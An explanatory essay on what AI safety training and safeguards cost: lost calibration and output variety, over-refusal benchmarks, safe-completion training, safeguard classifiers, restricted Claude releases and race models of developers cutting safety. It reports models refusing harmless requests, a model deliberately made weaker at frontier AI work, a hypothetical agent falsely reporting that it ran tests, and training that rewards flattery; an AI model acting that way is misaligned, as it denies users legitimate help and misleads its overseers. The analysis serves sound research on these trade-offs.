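where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 0.20 and half have none, so the error is 0.10.

Confidence here usually means the probability the model gives to the option it picks in a multiple-choice question. Users rarely see this number, and it may not match what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Good calibration also doesn't require knowledge, since a model that guesses among four options and gives each a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated.

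### Confidence before and after alignment

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and that RLHF greatly improved the score on TruthfulQA. But on part of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the RLHF version's calibration was significantly worse.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found the same pattern in eight open models. Alignment changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by at most five points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Calibration error rose in all eight, for example from 0.02 to 0.53 in Gemma-3-12B, from 0.06 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.06 to 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes the increase as consistently an order of magnitude, but the error grew by a factor of about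 3 in some models and up to 27 in others. The damage therefore probably depends a lot on how the developer trained the model.

The errors come from inflated confidence. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after alignment. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on the same test fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Training on rewards could produce this effect quite easily. Suppose a model faces many questions where option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and it can't tell the two cases apart. Pretraining pushes it to give A a probability of 0.6, because matching the real frequencies is the best way to predict text. But if training pays one point for each correct answer, always picking A earns 0.6 points per question, while picking A 60% of the time and B 40% earns only

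0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The trained model therefore moves towards giving answer A a probability of 1, although it is still right only 60% of the time. It also gives the same answer every time, so overconfidence and loss of variety may have the same cause.

### What merging recovers

Hu and colleagues tried to restore calibration by merging the base and aligned models, a form of the weight averaging that Lin and colleagues used to reduce forgetting. Hu and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-12B are below. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and a higher score means a safer model.

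| Share of aligned weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half merge is more accurate than either parent and has half the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues call such merges "sweet spots", which is fair if only accuracy and calibration matter. But this merge also lost 30 points on following instructions and the whole safety gain on ToxiGen. Even with 90% aligned weights, the merge lost about two thirds of the safety gain and recovered a fifth of the lost calibration. The researchers didn't run the safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B, but its instruction-following score (IFEval) fell from 73.0 to 39.2 at the same 90% setting.

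 Merging is therefore an expensive way to fix calibration in a model that people will use as an assistant.

The paper's defence is that developers have already published the base models, and that no merged model is less safe than its base. The Qwen results don't quite support the second claim. The base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen and every merge scored lower, between 57.8 and 59.3, although differences this small may be chance.

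Temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, divides the model's internal scores by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy or open-ended writing. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so it would suit someone who wants to keep the safety training and only needs a reliable confidence figure.

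### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers give a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. The crudest method is to count different words and short phrases. To compare meanings, researchers use another neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Variety is 1 minus the average similarity, so if three answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with each other, the variety is 0.2. Researchers can also use a model that detects contradictions and count answers as more varied if they contradict each other more often.

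In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) applied all three methods to 7-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. They generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT alone. The difference was much smaller when they compared single summaries of different posts, and the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference.

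RLHF also improved the summaries, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which the models hadn't trained on. Kirk and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between variety and generalisation, meaning how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs, but their evidence for this is indirect. In summarisation, the RLHF and SFT models lost about the same amount of quality when they moved to news articles. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better when following instructions with several steps, but on that task the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

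Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help, since it lowered variety as well as quality.

### Which stage of training removes variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models' answers were after each stage of post-training, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety of meaning after SFT, and the later stages hardly changed that. The version that answers directly kept 62% after SFT, 39% after DPO and 34% after the final stage.

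Both versions went through the same three stages, so the method alone can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data explain it. Two other models wrote the reasoning version's SFT answers, while the direct version's came from a wider range of sources. The direct version had started from the reasoning version's SFT model, so the broader data seem to have restored some variety. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody has varied only the number of sources.

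Reinforcement learning applied to the base model without SFT or DPO preserved 93% of the variety. But these models were much less reliable, solving 50–61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. An earlier paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether researchers measure single words or whole answers.

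Turning off the reasoning version's thinking didn't restore variety either. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they didn't try prompts that ask for varied answers.

### When less variety is a loss

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. A base model that gets a sum wrong in five different ways produces more varied answers than a model that gets it right every time. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On mathematics, 57–64% of the decline remained. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test, and 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

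Lower variety is also the aim when a request is dangerous, because a model that always refuses is safer than one that usually does. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, someone who asks 16 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one, assuming the tries are independent.

Repeated attempts at a hard problem help only if they differ. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 will succeed. If all 16 are copies of the same attempt, the chance stays at 20%. Karouzos and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect on HumanEval. The reasoning version solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for the direct version. Within 16 attempts, however, the direct version solved 98.2% and the reasoning version 95.7%.

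Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points, to about 80%. It raised the reasoning version's score by only 0.4 points, but that version already scored 93% with a single answer. Its accuracy would have been more useful to a developer than the base model's more varied answers.

The effect on creative writing is harder to judge. After post-training, variety of meaning in stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while variety of wording in the reasoning version rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the models told similar stories in different words. A judging model still picked these stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps a user who wants one good story, but may not help one who wants ten story ideas. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. Which viewpoints disappeared matters more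 than the percentage, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't be used to identify them.

### Similar answers from different models

A user whose model repeats itself may not get much more variety by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

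Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that these figures are hard to interpret without a better comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% of pairs already had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. Neither group collected answers from people, which would be needed to tell whether the models repeat themselves more than a crowd of human writers would.

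They also disputed the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In their own sample of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and there were many rarer images. This contradicts the two-cluster description but does little to ease the worry about lost variety, since four in five answers still used the same metaphor. More usefully, they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can still bring out at least some of it.

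### Whether safety training is responsible

None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for helpfulness and safety together, and Hu and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants. *Artificial Hivemind* compares finished models with each other, so its results could come from shared pretraining data as easily as from alignment. Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause. They found that variety fell after training on preferences about summaries, which does not involve refusing harmful requests, so variety can fall without any safety training.

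In Olmo 3, the largest losses came during SFT or DPO. Safety examples appear to be a small part of the SFT data, so they probably aren't the main reason for the decline, although a small dataset can have a large effect on the requests it covers.

At the halfway point, the merged Gemma model was as toxic as the base model on ToxiGen, yet its calibration error was still 11 times as high. The overconfidence remained even though the measured safety gain was gone, which suggests that much of it comes from parts of post-training other than safety training. But ToxiGen is only one safety test, and averaging weights is a crude way to separate the effects of training. Repeating the Tülu 3 team's test of safety data while also measuring calibration and variety would give a much clearer answer.

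## Deployed systems: refused requests, running costs and delayed releases

For users of a deployed assistant, the most visible drawback of safety measures is over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal is rare with randomly chosen requests, so researchers test for it with harmless questions that sound alarming.

### Tests of over-refusal

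*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these questions, written by hand. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, some are about crimes in video games, and others ask for a definition or a historical fact. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so *XSTest* also includes 200 similar questions that a model should refuse.

Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, and it mistook a question about buying a can of coke for a request for illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues think that models like this react too strongly to particular words. A standing instruction that Meta put before each conversation caused some of the refusals. Without it, outright refusals fell to 14%, and Meta removed it after criticism. GPT-4 did much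 better, refusing only 6.4% of the harmless questions outright and all but one of the harmful ones.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process. They had one language model write harmful requests and reword each into five harmless ones, then used three other models to filter out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 requests. About 1,000 of them, which at least three leading models had refused, became a harder test. These are the refusal rates on the harder test for some older and newer models:

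| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B: 3.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023): 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024): 12.7% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0% |

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The later GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, refused few harmless requests but only 62% of the harmful ones. The correlation describes how developers had set up their models by 2024, and it doesn't prove that refusing more harmful requests requires refusing more harmless ones. The GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless requests as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many more harmful ones.

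The refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cui and colleagues selected the harder requests because models had refused them. Some of those refusals may have been correct. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that passed their filter were still harmful. That could be as many as 1,440 of the 80,000 requests, which is more than the harder test contains.

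### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how this can go wrong. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the details of a circuit that ignites firework material from a distance. The model answered in full when they phrased the question as an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

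For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 1 and 0.6. The refusal earns 0.1 and the explanation 0.6, so the model learns to help as far as OpenAI's policy allows. Offering a safer alternative also counts as helpful.

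Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the new safety training by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the kind of safety training. They compared the two versions' answers to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. The version with the new training answered ambiguous requests more safely than the other version and was about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored more than a point higher on malicious requests but only slightly higher on harmless ones.

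The large gain is less impressive than it looks. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on this scale and a refusal with safety advice gets a 2, so a model can gain a whole point by refusing more informatively. The small gain on harmless requests is the better measure of progress on over-refusal. (The grading model did label some ambiguous requests as malicious, so a few legitimate users may have shared in the larger gain.)

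Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point with no loss of safety.

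On the biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's policy-breaking answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair is better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training. It suggests that some of the unhelpfulness caused by refusal training was unnecessary for safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries a smaller change, which keeps the model's decision to refuse but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

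### Safeguard classifiers

A developer can also use a safeguard classifier to block dangerous requests and answers, as in Claude Fable 5. This can't cause forgetting, because it doesn't change the main model's weights. But the developer has to pay for extra computing power, and the classifier blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had language models turn it into training examples. (This is separate from the constitution that sets out Claude's values.) The prototype resisted thousands of hours of attempts to get round it, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a real product.

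A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant. It amounted to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could be quite different. Refusals also depend on the range of forbidden topics. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

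*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes much less compute to run. It first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier for a closer look. In a one-month trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

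Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at roughly 1% and describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That percentage compares the new figure with the 0.38% from a year earlier, when both the traffic and the list of forbidden topics were different. Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for four designs, including their own version of the old one:

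| Design | Computing cost compared with the old design | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a more accurate one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, and two of the designs Anthropic passed over refused fewer requests than the one it chose. The improvement in computing cost, however, is large and convincing.

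### What a small error rate means

If an assistant receives a million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, 500 are refused. At an error rate of 0.38%, 3,800 are refused. Suppose the assistant also receives 100 dangerous requests and the classifier catches 95 of them. Even at the lower error rate, only 16% of the 595 blocked requests are dangerous.

These mistakes affect some users more than others. If 10,000 of the million requests are about biology or chemistry, and all 500 mistakes are among them, scientists have 5% of their requests wrongly refused and other users have none.

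Sharma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in practice. Their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Of 1,000 chemistry requests from ordinary chatbot users, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals that they caused in general traffic. The successor may have a similar problem, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

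Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions, so better models should help, but they can't solve the whole problem. A security researcher who wants to fix a flaw in a program has to find it first, and so does a criminal who wants to exploit it. If both ask for help in the same words, a classifier that sees only the conversation can't tell them apart. The developer has to help both, refuse both or find out who is asking.

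### Delayed and restricted releases

Anthropic faced this choice with its strongest models in 2026. In April, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release. It later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

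On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The wait of about two months is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's sense, though much shorter than the nine months he gave for GPT-3. Anthropic may have needed some of the wait to make the model cheaper to run rather than safer, since Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic kept the delay short by accepting more wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company wanted to release Fable quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but for most requests about biology and chemistry.

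The 5% includes requests that Anthropic meant to redirect, so it isn't an error rate. It is also a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier classifiers.

Business customers also had less privacy with Fable 5, because Anthropic required them to let it keep their data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

Anthropic had also made Fable less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, a restriction that was harder for users to detect. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, which attributes the restriction to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. AI researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage, and it had walked back the policy by the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable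 5*). Hidden limits like this are especially hard to measure because a deliberately weak answer looks like an ordinary failure, and a test of over-refusal would miss it.

The US government caused another interruption on 12 June, when it restricted foreign nationals' access to both models and Anthropic responded by suspending them for all customers. The newsletter writer Zieminski (2026) reports that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. Customers lost access for those 19 days because of government policy, not Anthropic's safeguards.

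Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the biology safeguards now react to 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than when Fable 5 came out. Research questions in the life sciences still go to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Fable may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them. The announcement doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, so a fall of 85% could be from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%.

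The same announcement has the most direct measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1. Both versions have the same weights, so the 5.1-point difference probably comes from the tasks that Fable's safeguards redirected to weaker models.

But this comparison doesn't measure any ability the model lost in safety training, because both versions went through it. Anthropic doesn't sell a copy without that training. It doesn't even sell a version of the trained model with every safeguard off, as the blogger Heloir Yan pointed out about the June release in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outsiders therefore depend on the comparisons the company chooses to publish.

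Anthropic kept the two access levels in November, when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one model. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Most users now get a model of this class at once, whereas nearly everyone had to wait in April, but specialists still have to pass a check or accept weaker answers in their own field.

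It isn't clear how much legitimate work these specialists lose. Anthropic's figures count interruptions, which could range from a minute's annoyance to an abandoned project. The count could also fall simply because biologists learn that Fable won't help them and stop asking.

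## Competition: whether the cost of safety leads developers to skip it

A biologist who gets weaker answers from Claude Fable 5.2 can take the same questions to another company. Anthropic can probably withstand losing a few such customers, but a developer that accepts many disadvantages for safety could fall behind one that accepts none. Even a small alignment tax matters when rivals are close. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on extra safety work and still release first, but one with a one-month lead can't. If developers all cut safety work to avoid falling behind, they may all take risks that none of them wants.

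### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

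A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two developers with e and µ both equal to 1, where neither knows how capable either of them is, each has an even chance of winning if both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which adds roughly 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, to its expected payoff. The added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. It therefore gains by cutting, and its rival has the same reason to cut. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal, and the winner's system then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If both had kept complete safety, each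 would still have had an even chance of winning, with twice the expected payoff.

With n teams, the safety level they settle on is

s = µ / (e · n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower it because each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the risk its own system would create. A higher µ raises it because skill then decides the race more than cutting corners does.

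The paper also has formulas for teams that know more about each other. They give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

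Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader also reduces its safety when a rival is close behind. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one that is ahead by 1 or more chooses complete safety. Extra teams can reduce the danger if µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team, which has little reason to reduce safety.

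In the model, reducing the alignment tax can also lower the risk of disaster. A team gives up one unit of capability for complete safety, and halving that loss has the same effect as doubling µ. In the example with two developers, halving the loss would lower the risk from 50% to zero.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, no customers, no regulator and no chance to learn from a smaller accident. But its result about extra rivals doesn't depend on all these details. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found something similar in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources were split among more firms, a larger share went to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them raced even though reaching AGI had a negative expected value for them.

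It is less clear that people behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play a race in which a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The study's preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

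A later exploratory analysis found that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it leaves out the main feature of an AI disaster, that other people would suffer too.

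### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Reducing how much performance developers must give up for safety never increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can in a later model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built a web app for the later model, explains that model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* (SPT stands for safety-performance tradeoff).

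Each company chooses how to balance safety against performance. A breakthrough in alignment lets it build a safer system with the same performance, but the company can use some of the improvement to build a more capable and riskier system instead. This is called risk compensation, and it also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition strengthens the effect because a company that uses the improvement for performance can beat one that doesn't.

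Suppose every unit of performance adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a company builds a system with a performance of 10, so the risk is 20%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. If the company keeps performance at 10, the risk falls to 10%. If it raises performance to 15, the risk is 15%, and at 20 it is back to 20%. Beyond that, disaster is more likely than it was before the breakthrough. Total risk rises when performance grows by a larger factor than the risk per unit shrinks.

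Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In Trager's model, it happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Present alignment methods may well fail the first condition, since Leike expected them to stop working on stronger models.

Companies also can't raise performance without limit. If nobody can yet build a system with a performance above 12, the risk in the illustration can't exceed 12% after the breakthrough. A company that was already building the most capable system it could can't turn extra safety into performance, so the breakthrough always reduces its risk. Oddly, this implies that alignment research helps most when companies care least about safety. Companies that were limiting performance for the sake of safety have room to become less careful, so only a large improvement is sure to reduce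 their risk. The model leaves out the possibility that alignment research itself raises the limit on performance, which would allow some risk compensation even among companies already at the limit.

The release of Claude Fable 5 could be a mild case of risk compensation. Its safeguards made the model safer, but they also made a public release possible, which gave many more people access to a more capable model. Nobody has measured whether the total risk went up or down.

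(The phrase "safety tax" also comes from this kind of modelling. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had it in their subtitle two years before Huang and colleagues applied it to reasoning models.)

### What developers promised and what they did

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received close to the promised fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly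 turned down its requests.

These accounts are good evidence that the company put other uses of its chips ahead of its promise. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because a company with no rivals would also want chips for its products. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of today's total is 1.25% of the total in four years.

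OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protect its own system better than the rival did. This is partly reasonable, because a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

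Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing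 development*.

An appendix to the new policy covers models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

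The argument may be right, but it also suits a company that wants to continue development. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to act on it. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust because people had relied on the earlier commitments.

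Companies still accept some safety costs while their rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its strongest model in April 2026, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic also promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones whatever its rivals do, and its newer classifiers are cheap to run. So the record doesn't show developers skipping safety altogether. They keep paying for measures whose cost is small and known, but avoid promises whose cost has no limit, such as a pause that could last for years.

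### When alignment pays for itself

The race models assume that safety work only puts a developer at a disadvantage, which is wrong for much alignment work. People who pay for a model want it to follow their instructions, tell the truth and leave their files alone. RLHF spread through the industry because it turned text predictors into products that people could use and preferred, as with InstructGPT. OpenAI's safe-completion training also made answers more helpful. Where alignment work makes a model more useful to customers, a developer that skips it loses them, so competition leads companies to do more of it.

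This commercial pressure probably grows as models do longer tasks. An agent that works alone for a day and then falsely reports that it ran tests could do its user much more harm than a chatbot that wastes a minute by misunderstanding a question. A company that could prevent such false reports would have a more valuable product.

But customers only pay to prevent failures that they notice and that hurt them. They may not notice that a model is overconfident, and they may even like one that flatters them. In such cases, the market rewards a model for seeming aligned, which RLHF can also do.

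Other measures mainly protect people who aren't customers. A classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons makes the world safer, but most users notice it only when it occasionally refuses a request by mistake. Suppose such a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which the company would have borne $5 million through lawsuits and lost reputation. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but the company loses $5 million by adopting the safeguard.

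Research on aligning future models has a similar problem, because it brings in no revenue today and rivals can use it once it is published. Delaying a release to gather more evidence has the least commercial return. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do much of the work that makes current models behave well, but much less of the work needed to justify trusting stronger ones. Protecting a model's weights from theft is partly an exception, since the weights are also the company's most valuable property.

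When a safety measure doesn't benefit a developer overall, someone has to persuade or force the developer to adopt it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as having a limited safety budget, meaning the amount of usefulness they are willing to give up. Researchers can reduce the usefulness lost for each unit of safety, or try to increase the budget. This description fits well for a developer that shares the researchers' worries but is in a hurry, and for one whose safety-minded employees can bargain for the measures they think best.

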